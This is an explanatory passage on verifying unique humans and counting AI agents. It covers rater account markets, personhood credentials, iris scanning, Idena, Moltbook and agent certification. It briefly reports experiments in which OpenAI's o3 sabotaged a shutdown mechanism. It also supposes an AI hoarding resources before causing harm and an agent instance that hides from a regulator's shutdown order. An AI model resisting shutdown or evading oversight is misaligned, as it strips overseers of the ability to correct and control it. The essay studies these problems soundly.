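Outlier is a platform where freelancers write prompts and rank answers. It belongs to Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, people join platforms of this kind by giving a name, an address and a phone number, which they confirm through a link. They then supply an identity document and tax information and set up payment, usually through PayPal. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that Scale AI's privacy policy also allows the company and service providers such as Persona, an identity verification firm, to collect selfies and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards.

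Confirming a phone number shows that the applicant controls it, but one person can have several. A document shows that someone of that name probably exists, and a video of the applicant's face helps to show that the document is theirs. None of these checks shows whether the applicant has enrolled before, so the company has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. Tax numbers are convenient for this because a country normally gives each resident only one. But someone who has lived in two countries may have two tax numbers and two valid documents, and then comparing faces may be the only way to detect the duplicate.

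AI has also made faces easier to fake. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that AI can simulate a realistic person on a video call, and recommend that standards bodies reconsider how much they trust selfie checks without other evidence. Even so, an attacker who wants 200 paid accounts needs 200 sets of documents that pass, which are much harder to get than 200 email addresses. Buying or renting accounts that other people have already opened may be easier.

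### Accounts for sale and for rent

Two reporters working with AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, found Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people traded rater accounts. Members mentioned the company Outlier most often, but some offered accounts on other platforms, including Prolific.

The main motive appears to be pay. Outlier sets its rates by country, so a rater in Kenya or India can earn much more through an account registered in Europe or North America. One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour, while access to an Indian account, which pays much less, was offered for $25. A reporter sent the $70 and then another $30 that the seller demanded for extra software, but the seller asked for a further $50 and never handed over the account.

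When an account is rented, the owner keeps it, someone else does the tasks, and they share the earnings. The reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the pay to whoever did the work. One Kenyan rater replied that this was "not bad", although the owner of a Canadian account was paying him 50%. Another man said he managed a team of raters and was short of work because Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

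Only some of these arrangements distort the count:

| Arrangement | Accounts | People judging |
|---|---|---|
| An owner rents one account to one rater | 1 | 1 |
| One rater works on five rented accounts | 5 | 1 |
| A family shares an account | 1 | Several |
| A manager runs 40 accounts with a team | 40 | Anywhere from 1 to 40 or more |

When someone rents a single account, the developer still gets one person's judgements from it, but may be wrong about who that person is, which matters if it wanted the opinions of Canadians. A rater with five rented accounts is carrying out a Sybil attack in Douceur's sense, even if five real people opened them with genuine documents. Family sharing, which AlgorithmWatch reports is common in online gig work, makes the count too low because several people work through one account. The manager's case is the hardest to classify, because the forty people may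 each be giving their own opinion or may all be following the manager's instructions.

The evidence shows that a market for accounts exists, but not how many have changed hands. Nearly all of it comes from people who wanted to sell something or find work, and the one purchase the reporters attempted was a scam. Such scams may help Outlier by making accounts more expensive to buy. If only one seller in four delivers, a buyer spends about $280 on average to get a $70 account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts promptly. It didn't answer directly when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work.

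People trade accounts in other kinds of gig work too. A Tech Transparency Project investigation found 80 Facebook groups, with up to 800,000 members, where people could buy or rent driver accounts for ride-sharing and delivery services (Fortune, 2025). Some delivery riders lend accounts to friends who have no legal right to work. These people want wages, and few of them have any reason to care which chatbot answer wins, but someone who did care could buy accounts from the same sellers.

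### Raters who use AI

Even the right person may be using AI to make the judgements. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, the largest of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said people had been fired for using AI. One contractor said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

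Confirming that a rater used AI is difficult. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must not use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. They have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and must not tell the person why they are suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide next time. This might work reasonably well for contractors who write long critiques, but a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves much less to examine.

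A developer wastes money when raters copy a model's choices, because it could get those choices more cheaply by querying the model directly. It also loses information. Human ratings are useful partly because they can show where a model's choices differ from what people want, and copied ratings hide those differences.

Identity checks can't guarantee honest effort either. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. This rater may well be one person with one account who uses no AI, so the company could count its raters correctly and still get useless or harmful ratings. The contractor doubted that their choices made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

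### What closer checks cost the raters

The obvious response to rented accounts and hidden AI use is to watch raters more closely. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, published on 27 October 2026, announced that the privacy group had filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers.

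According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints allege that workers had to send identity documents and face video to Persona, and that these checks were invasive and repeated without explanation. The French complaint alleges that one tracking tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters counted up to 19 trackers in the filings it saw. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be used to replay a whole work session as a video.

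Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and requires consent for them, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. On some projects another tool logs working time and screen activity, but a spokesperson said that it runs only if contributors agree to it and turn it on. EconoTimes notes that no regulator has made a finding on the complaints.

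Whatever the regulators decide, it is hard to detect more kinds of cheating without collecting more personal data. A company that only wants to prevent duplicate accounts can check each person once and then delete most of what it collected. It has to see the owner's face again, perhaps many times, to notice that an account has changed hands, and it has to watch the work itself to notice that a chatbot is doing the rating. Keystrokes are among the best evidence available, since unusual typing was the most effective sign of an AI agent in the survey study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues. They are also some of the most intrusive data a company can collect about someone working at home.

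Companies may also share the data they collect to catch fraud. DeleteMe, a company that removes people's personal data from websites, says Outlier's privacy policy allows it to share information with business partners, customers, advertising networks and law enforcement, among others.

The company's mistakes also harm honest raters. Suppose the wrong people control 2% of 900,000 accounts, or 18,000. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 16,200 accounts correctly and 8,820 by mistake. More than a third of the flagged accounts will belong to honest raters, although the check is right about 99% of the time. The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* alleges that Outlier has closed hundreds of honest contractors' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal, and kept money they had earned. The petition gives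 only one side of the dispute, but with this many accounts, even a good check would produce thousands of such complaints unless somebody reviewed its decisions.

### Personhood credentials for open pools

Visitors to a public leaderboard are unlikely to send a passport scan before voting, and the site may not want to store a million scans. Adler and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, suggest that someone else could check each visitor once. The visitor would receive a personhood credential and could then show any number of sites that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

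A system of this kind has to meet two requirements. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link a person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool everything they know. It isn't obvious that a system can do both, because the usual way to stop people registering twice is to record who they are.

1. Ann's phone picks a long random number, the secret, and calculates a public value from it. Nobody can work backwards from the value to the secret. Ann goes to an issuer, perhaps a tax office, which checks that she is eligible and hasn't received a credential before. It then adds her public value to a published list. The secret never leaves her phone.
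2. When Ann opens an account on a rating site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that she knows the secret behind one of the values on the list. If the list has a million values, the site learns only that its visitor is one of a million people.
3. Her phone also calculates a pseudonym for that site,

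pseudonym = hash(secret | name of the site)

and the proof covers this calculation too, so she can't send a different number.

If Ann tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce the same pseudonym, and the site turns her away. On another site she has a different pseudonym, which looks unrelated to the first. The tax office knows that Ann enrolled, but it doesn't know her secret, so it can't calculate her pseudonyms. A site can therefore limit each person to 50 ratings a day, or ban someone permanently, without ever learning anyone's name. (It may still recognise Ann in other ways, for example if she uses the same email address everywhere.)

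If Ann loses the phone that holds her secret, the tax office has to replace her old value on the list. Her new secret gives her a new pseudonym, and the site can't tell that she already has an account. The remedy, as with puzzle-based identities, is to require a fresh proof from every account once a month. Ann's old account will soon fail, because its secret no longer matches anything on the list.

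The cryptography doesn't replace the certifier. A corrupt issuer could add 10,000 invented values to its list, and the privacy protections would make this harder to spot, because sites can't investigate who is behind each pseudonym. Adler and colleagues list unchecked issuer power among the main risks. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) likewise relies on trusted authorities to attest that people are unique. The framework can also prove chosen facts about someone, such as age or membership of an institution. That could help a developer who wants hospital staff to rate medical answers but doesn't need their names.

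### Several issuers

Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers because some people distrust their government, others have no identity documents, and a single issuer could exclude anyone it chose from much of the internet. But each issuer has records only of the people it has enrolled. So if a site accepts credentials from k issuers, a person who qualifies with all of them can open k accounts, each with its own secret and an unrelated pseudonym.

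Suppose a site has 1,000 honest users with one account each, and 50 attackers. With one issuer, the attackers hold 50 of 1,050 accounts, or about 5%. With five, they can hold 250 of 1,250, or 20%. This resembles Douceur's first lemma, with the number of issuers in place of the resource ratio. But the site chooses the number of issuers, so an attacker with 65 million times as much computing power as everyone else still gets only five accounts.

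The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records before enrolling anyone, but they would have to share the personal data that many people chose a particular issuer to protect. The site can also accept a range instead of an exact count of its users. For example, 600 of its accounts might have credentials from a tax office and 400 from a bank. If both issuers are honest and holders keep their credentials to themselves, neither group contains duplicates, so the site has between 600 and 1,000 users.

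### World and the error rate of irises

A tax office can look up whether it has already enrolled someone. An issuer that wants to serve everyone, including people without documents, needs another way to check, and the best-known attempt identifies people by their eyes.

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project of the company Tools for Humanity. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a string of numbers, the iris code. If the code differs enough from every code already in the system, the person gets a World ID, which works much like Ann's credential. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October 2026 the project launched tools for banks that combine its credentials with liveness checks and a way to verify AI agents. A liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, is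 a sensible addition because an iris scan at enrolment can't show who is holding the phone a year later.

Searching for duplicates is much more demanding than unlocking a phone, because each new person has to be told apart from everyone already enrolled. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten million people make about 50 trillion. Even if the chance of mistaking two different people for one is only one in a trillion, the system will produce about 50 false matches. Each one normally prevents an honest newcomer from enrolling.

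Fifty mistakes in ten million enrolments are few enough to sort out by hand. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people:

| People enrolled | Expected false matches | Share of people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 billion | 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 billion | 32 million | 1 in 250 |

A less accurate measurement fails with far fewer people. Suppose a face recognition system confuses one pair of strangers in a million. That is accurate enough to check a rater against their own passport photo. But if a platform with 900,000 raters used it to search for duplicate accounts, it would make about 405 billion comparisons and get some 405,000 false matches. The platform would have to narrow the search first, for instance by comparing only raters with the same date of birth. These figures assume that every pair is equally easy to confuse,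 but relatives tend to look alike.

The opposite error is failing to recognise someone who has already enrolled. If this happens once in 1,000 attempts, and 100,000 people try to enrol a second time, about 100 will get a second credential. The issuer can reduce these misses by treating less similar codes as matches, but then it will turn away more honest people. Users of a leaderboard would probably prefer the stricter setting, because the people it harms are the ones who never get in.

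Attackers may also fool the device. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) quote the project's own expectation, from its white paper, that the Orb "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors". They add that biometric data is a risky basis for a credential because people can't change their irises after a leak. To limit this danger, World stores only the iris code unless the person lets it keep the scan.

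### Idena and the people behind the accounts

Some systems try to count people without documents or biometrics by relying on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. If everyone goes to a local meeting at the same hour and collects one token, nobody can collect two, although the people at each meeting have to trust those at the others not to hand out extras. Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, moved the meeting online.

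Every one to three weeks, at a fixed time, all of Idena's users had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. This applies Douceur's simultaneous test to human attention, which is distributed far more equally than computing power. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotal evidence that a few unusually quick people could maintain two accounts, and very few could maintain three. They report that bots failed to create fake accounts before May 2022, when their study ends. The puzzles would probably be a much weaker obstacle to today's AI models.

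Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked up 20% of each account's rewards, and anyone who withdrew the locked money lost the account's verified status. Buying an account was therefore risky, because the seller could withdraw the money straight after the sale and make the account worthless. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that this worked, so for nearly three years Idena did much of what a personhood system should do by keeping out bots, limiting nearly everyone to one account and suppressing the market in used ones.

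Operators got around this by hiring people. Idena paid each account a reward, typically between $2 and $14 per session, for about 15 minutes' work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage in Indonesia at $0.72 an hour, so an operator paying that rate would spend 18 cents on a session that might bring in $14. The workers solved the puzzles, while the operator held the secret keys and controlled the accounts. Some workers didn't know their account had a key. One user who had asked the developers to improve the mobile app later turned out to be running more than 1,400 paid accounts in Indonesia.

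By May 2022, 23 operators, fewer than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of nearly half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. One of the paper's authors founded Idena and another holds its currency, but they had little reason to exaggerate a result so embarrassing to the project. It is harder to tell how many users were being exploited, because payments on the blockchain looked the same whether a group was exploitative or voluntary. Some groups seem to have been voluntary, with members who understood the system and preferred to let someone else run the software.

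Idena then changed its rules so that an account's rewards depended partly on how much currency it had locked up, with each extra coin counting for less than the one before. A rule like this normally encourages rich participants to split their money between identities. On Idena, each extra identity required another person at every session, which would stop most participants but not an operator who already had 1,400 people.

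A rating site could face the same problem even if every credential belonged to a different living person. In the earlier example of a chatbot's users rating answers about a small company, an attacker needed just over 200 extra ratings to reverse a 70% preference. If each person can rate that subject only once, the attacker has to rent just over 200 credentials from people who will keep quiet about it. At $2 to $14 each, the credentials would cost roughly $400 to $2,800, much more than 200 email addresses. The expense and the trouble of finding those people would probably deter a prankster, but a company trying to protect its reputation could easily afford the credentials.

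The site would also have less chance of noticing than Idena's developers did. They became suspicious because many accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment, in publicly visible payments. An attacker who rents personhood credentials can pay the holders in cash, so the site's records would show 200 pseudonyms with no visible connection between them.

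## What counts as one AI agent, and why agents cannot prove it by tests

Personhood credentials count something definite, since people rarely disagree about what one person is, but nobody has settled what one AI agent is. A site that gathered more than a million agents in early 2026 published a count that meant very little.

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. Within days it reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read its database with a key left visible in the code of its web pages. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, and it could not check whether a poster was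 an AI or a person with a script.

Gal Nagli, who works at Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. A few days later, Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, gave the number as one million. If Moltbook's total included these accounts, they made up at least a third of it.

This is the attack in Douceur's second lemma, where one machine passes tests one after another, except that Moltbook set no test. Each extra identity took only as long as sending a request. At one registration per second, a program would register 500,000 identities in under six days, or sooner if it sent many requests at once.

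### Were there really 17,000 owners?

The figure of 17,000 is also a count of accounts. Moltbook's list of owners recorded their names on the social network X, so the site was in effect using X as its certifier, much as CFS used ICANN. But one person could open a dozen X accounts, use each to own agents, and appear on the list as a dozen owners.

The list may also have left people out. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human as optional, and a company's staff might share one account. The true number of people could be lower or higher than 17,000. The average of 88 agents per person is even less informative, because it falls to about 59 without Nagli's 500,000 accounts, and a few other bulk registrations could explain much of the rest.

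Counting only accounts that do something gives a much smaller number. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents, 12% of the 1.5 million. But one operator can inflate this count too. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, nearly all on a single day. These made up about a third of the comments collected at that stage. The same number of comments, posted one per account, could have made 131,399 accounts look active.

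### One firm, four counts

Suppose a firm sells translations on a marketplace for AI agents. It runs 150 instances of model X and 50 of model Y, and these 200 instances share 50 accounts. Fifty other firms also sell there, each with one account and one instance of model Y.

| Unit | The firm | The whole market | The firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | 1 | 51 | 2% |
| Accounts | 50 | 100 | 50% |
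| Instances | 200 | 250 | 80% |
| Models | 2 | 2 | Uses both, but shares Y with everyone else |

All four counts are correct, and they suit different purposes.

A customer who loses money because of a bad translation needs to find the principal, because the principal can pay. If the law treated the 50 accounts as 50 sellers, the firm could abandon the one that was sued and carry on with the other 49.

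Votes should probably be assigned by principal as well. If sellers vote on the marketplace's fees and each account has a vote, the firm can tie any vote by itself. If each instance has a vote, the firm wins every time, and it could start another thousand instances on the day of the vote.

Market share depends on sales, not on any of the counts. If the firm makes $30,000 of the market's $100,000 in monthly sales, its share is 30%. A competition regulator needs to know which accounts belong to the firm so that it can add up their sales, but it doesn't need to know how many instances did the work.

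Safety monitoring needs to track both models and instances. If hidden text in a document can take control of model Y, 100 instances across all 51 firms are at risk. The same flaw in model X would affect 150 instances, but they all belong to one firm, so a single phone call might be enough to stop them. If one agent is deleting a customer's files, somebody has to find that particular instance.

Published definitions of an agent differ in the same way. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, defines each agent by a unique identifier on the blockchain, its cryptographic keys, its declared capabilities, a reference to its model and its degree of autonomy. The model may stay hidden. If the translation firm's accounts were blockchain addresses, the firm would count as 50 agents under this definition. The definition suits a ledger, which only has to record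 which account may spend which money.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by the cycle it runs. A model plans the next step, software called a harness turns the plan into an action and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. Further software, called a scaffold, provides tools and memory. By this definition, the firm has 200 agents if each instance runs its own cycle.

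### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, starts from what the law needs to hold someone responsible and distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banking rules tie transactions to a customer. Thick identity divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

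Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity, which lets the law punish the principal, isn't enough, because principals can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They think the law should also be able to act on AI agents directly, for example by confiscating money that an agent needs for its task, just as it doesn't rely on employers alone to prevent crimes by their employees. Their argument assumes only that an agent changes course when one way of reaching its goal becomes harder, not that it has feelings.

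Such penalties have to fall on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on for both, so the law has to treat them as one.

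By this standard, the number of agents depends on how the instances' goals fit together. Fifty instances working towards the same result might be one agent, while two copies of a model with conflicting instructions might be two. Accounts and hardware would not show the difference, and behaviour is unreliable because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues add that agents can combine several companies' models, exist for only a few seconds, or have their parts replaced one by one.

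### A company run by AI

One proposed solution is to create a legal unit called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be a legal person that humans own and AI systems run, and it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Whoever held its main cryptographic key could act for it and give other instances narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. A bank would check the key and wouldn't need to know how many instances were involved.

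A public record of owners would provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop through incentives. An AI system that shared full control of an A-corp with a system that had different goals would risk losing the A-corp's money, including what it needs to pay for computing, so it would have reason to share control only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps that made bad choices would run out of money, so the survivors should tend to act like single agents. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the A-corp system voluntarily, and want the law eventually to require it for agents that deal with the public.

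They consider several objections, including that an AI might behave well until it had accumulated enough resources to do serious harm. They reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. The courts' power helps only if the harm is slow enough for them to act, or if the fear of confiscation prevents it.

The proposal also has a Sybil problem, because one owner could form many A-corps. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues reply that each one would cost money to register and fund, and that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain nothing by doing so. If a marketplace gave every A-corp a vote and each cost $500 to set up, an owner could buy 50 votes for $25,000, which might be worth it. Limited liability is another reason to form many A-corps, because an owner who put each risky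 job in a separate one could lose only what that one held. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the owners of underfunded A-corps. For voting, counting owners is simpler, which means the marketplace would rely on thin identity again.

Copies of one model in different A-corps are harder to deal with. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal works whether or not an AI treats its copies' interests as its own, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". That condition will often fail, since thousands of unrelated owners may use the same popular model. If copies in two A-corps share a goal and don't care which of them achieves it, fining one A-corp leaves the copy in the other free to continue, as with the second pair of twins.

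It isn't clear how often models behave this way. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that no other copy existed. This suggests that the existence of copies can affect a model's behaviour, but the effect was fairly small, and the models date from 2025.

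### Puzzles measure the operator's hardware

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can count them from its own records. Counting becomes difficult when agents from different organisations meet, especially in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, where no central authority governs them. A site that deals with such agents might try Douceur's resource challenges, but these measure computers, and an agent doesn't correspond to any particular computer. Its harness may run on a laptop while its model runs in a data centre, where many other instances share the same chips.

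Suppose a site has to admit agents whose harness runs on a single processor core, and it sends every account a hash puzzle with the same deadline. An operator who also runs models will probably have graphics cards. One high-end card hashes about 3,500 times as fast as a core, so by Lemma 1 it is enough to present about 3,500 identities. This resource ratio depends on the operator's equipment, whether the operator normally runs one agent or thirty. Thirty people whose agents share one small rented server may all fail, because their puzzles compete for the same processor.

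The site could instead set a task that requires a language model, such as writing a short essay on a new topic within 30 seconds. If the site tests accounts one after another, a single instance can write essays for 2,880 accounts a day. If it tests them all at once, the operator can start more instances. At one cent per essay, passing the test for 1,000 accounts costs $10.

Idena's simultaneous puzzles worked better because nobody can copy a person for two minutes, so its largest operators had to recruit hundreds of people. An operator of AI agents can start a thousand instances for the test and shut them down afterwards. This may not even be cheating, since a thousand instances really did exist for half a minute. Repeating the test every hour would raise the bill to $240 a day, but the test would then work as a recurring fee. It would show how much the operator will pay, and the number of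 instances could still change as soon as each test ended.

### Questions identify a model at best

Another approach is to compare what accounts write. The classifiers that recognised models on Chatbot Arena show that writing can reveal which model produced an answer, but it doesn't establish whether two accounts share an operator. Strangers who use the same model may write alike, and one operator's accounts may write differently because models choose their words partly at random and follow whatever instructions they get. Many Moltbook agents, which run on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, take their personality from a text file, and an operator could easily produce fifty such files.

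Agents' descriptions of themselves are little help in deciding what counts as one agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 62% of Moltbook agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology. The words in their profiles overlapped only 2.3% with the words in their posts, and 97.9% never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile.

Asking agents what they remember doesn't establish how many there are either, because one instance can read fifty memory files and fifty instances can read the same file. An agent that recalls a detail from yesterday's conversation shows that it can access a record of that conversation. This is evidence of persistence, like signing two messages with the same key.

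Timing can reveal more than text. Li found that comments from the four accounts that wrote so many were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so comparing the texts would have suggested several authors. But when more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although the texts were varied enough that several operators could have been working together.

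Evidence like this can show that accounts are linked, but not that they are separate. Random delays of a few hours would have hidden the 12-second pattern, and the accounts would have looked like unrelated agents even though the same person ran them.

### Tests that only an AI can pass

A site for AI agents may also want to keep humans out. A researcher at the security firm Tenable used an AI coding tool to write a program that could post, comment and vote on Moltbook, then registered a few accounts and posed as a bot. The researcher worried that typing errors would look suspicious, or that they would have to prove they weren't human, but nobody seemed to notice.

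Moltbook could have asked each new account to write a 300-word poem within two seconds, which is faster than any human can write. A poem delivered on time would have shown that the account had access to an AI model, but not that the model wrote the account's later posts, because a person can forward the request to a chatbot and write everything else by hand.

Li tried to separate humans from agents afterwards by the regularity of their posting. OpenClaw agents normally wake up on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more on Moltbook, while people interrupt them at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.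 Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were classed as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced, and 30% fell in between.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals and an agent's schedule can be irregular. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, and Li takes this to mean that human-run accounts returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this by explaining a rise in regular posting over the following days as the result of automatic agents returning first. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 Moltbook agents over 61 days, concludes that nobody can tell from the data whether a given agent is autonomous, follows a human's directions or is a human.

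Even a perfect test of whether an AI is answering would not show how many agents there are. If 1,000 accounts pass, there could be 1,000 agents, or one model that answered 1,000 times.

### Do agents need to be unique?

Perhaps the search for unique agents is a mistake. A person is a natural unit with an equal claim to a vote, so someone who votes twice takes influence from everyone else. An agent has no comparable boundary, so the translation firm can merge its 200 instances into one or split them into 2,000 without harming anyone, as long as its votes, debts and privileges stay the same.

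For liability, voting and market share, this seems right. The marketplace can ignore the number of agents and focus on who is behind them. The argument would be weaker if AI agents had interests that mattered in themselves, because then their number would matter. Arbel and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether agents have such interests.

Safety monitoring sometimes requires knowing the number of instances, though. Suppose one of the firm's instances of model X breaks into a customer's network, and a regulator orders the firm to stop every instance. The firm reports that it has stopped 150. The regulator can see that the accounts are inactive, but it can't detect a 151st instance by sending challenges if that instance doesn't reply. It would have to ask whoever runs the servers.

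## Who could certify AI agents

Whether the regulator can find a 151st instance of model X depends on where the model runs. If it runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can look up every session the firm has open. If the firm has downloaded the model onto its own computer, perhaps nobody outside the firm knows about the extra instance.

Several parties could certify AI agents: the developer, the platforms where agents meet, the cloud companies that rent out computers, the makers of security chips, public registries, and the issuers of credentials that tie an agent to a person or firm. They count different things, and most let one principal hold more than one identity.

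### Platforms

A marketplace can check sellers, account by account, before it lets their agents in, much as a data vendor checks raters. If it asks for company papers and compares each new seller with the existing ones, it can limit each firm to one account, though it can't tell whether one instance of an agent or thirty are using it.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this kind of link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding", and compare it to a car's number plate. An intermediary can keep the identity private and release it only when needed, for instance for a lawsuit. They expect platforms to do much to spread the practice, because customers are more willing to deal with an agent if a person is responsible for it, and because fake accounts cost platforms money. In one case they cite, someone defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars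 by generating songs and streaming them from fake accounts.

Outsiders have to trust the platform to check its accounts, and a platform may prefer a high count to an accurate one. Moltbook's count of 1.5 million agents may be an example. Even an honest platform counts only its own accounts. A firm with one account on each of 20 marketplaces has 20 identities, and if it cheats customers on one marketplace, the other 19 may never find out. Login tokens don't carry that information between marketplaces, since each token works for a single service.

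A platform's checks are most useful when several organisations deploy agents under an agreed set of rules, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance. On the open internet, there may be no platform to check the agents.

### Model developers

Many agents rely on a company, often the model's developer, to run the model for them. That company sees every request to the model and knows which customer to bill. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that such companies could give each instance an identifier and send it along whenever the instance contacts another service. If an instance creates others, their identifiers could include a link to its own. A bank that received 40 requests could then see that they came from 40 descendants of a single instance.

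The developer can count sessions reliably, but a session isn't always an agent. In one example from the same paper, a user's program combines the outputs of two instances, so the developer sees two while everyone else deals with one agent. A user can also copy a session's history into a new session by hand. The new session's identifier has no link to the old one, so an agent with a bad record can get a clean record in a few seconds.

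A principal can get more identities by opening several customer accounts or by buying from several developers. An agent can also send successive requests to different companies' models, and each company would certify a separate instance. If every service asked for identifiers issued by developers, the developers could record which services each customer's agents used.

This kind of certification does not cover open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, modify them, and run the model without sending the developer a request. For this reason, Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on infrastructure that certifying developers and cloud providers could be ineffective if many people run their own agents.

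### Cloud providers

Someone who downloads a large model still needs a powerful computer to run it, and many people rent one. A cloud provider knows who pays for each machine. It could tell the regulator that the firm rents ten machines with graphics cards, and it could switch them off. It would have more trouble counting the agents running on them, because one machine can process requests for many instances at once.

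Cloud systems already issue identities to the programs that run on them. Under a standard called SPIFFE, a program gets a certificate that shows which machine or container (an isolated space for running software) it occupies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this identifies the infrastructure but not the model. It also doesn't limit how many identities a customer can have, since one who starts 1,000 containers can get 1,000 valid certificates.

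Others have to trust the provider to know its customers, and a firm can rent from three providers or through three subsidiaries. It can also leave the cloud, because smaller models run on an ordinary desktop computer. An agent hosted at home has no cloud provider to certify it, so a service that accepted only cloud certificates would shut out hobbyists along with attackers.

### Security chips

Douceur mentions the EMBASSY platform, which tied each machine to a cryptographic key inside its hardware. This is the idea behind hardware attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip and certifies the matching public key. A service sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of the running software. The signature shows that a genuine chip is present and which software the chip reported.

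EMBASSY relied on a company, Wave Systems, so it had a certifier in Douceur's terms, and each identity corresponded to one machine. A service that allows one account per chip forces an attacker to buy hardware for each additional account. If the cheapest device with a suitable chip costs $50, 1,000 identities cost $50,000, while 1,000 ordinary key pairs cost almost nothing.

Security chips, like hash puzzles, count machines rather than agents. A company with 500 old laptops would have 500 identities, while all the customers renting the same server would share one. Leaked keys are a more serious problem, because anyone who extracts a chip's key can imitate that chip in software, and anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can certify any number of machines that don't exist.

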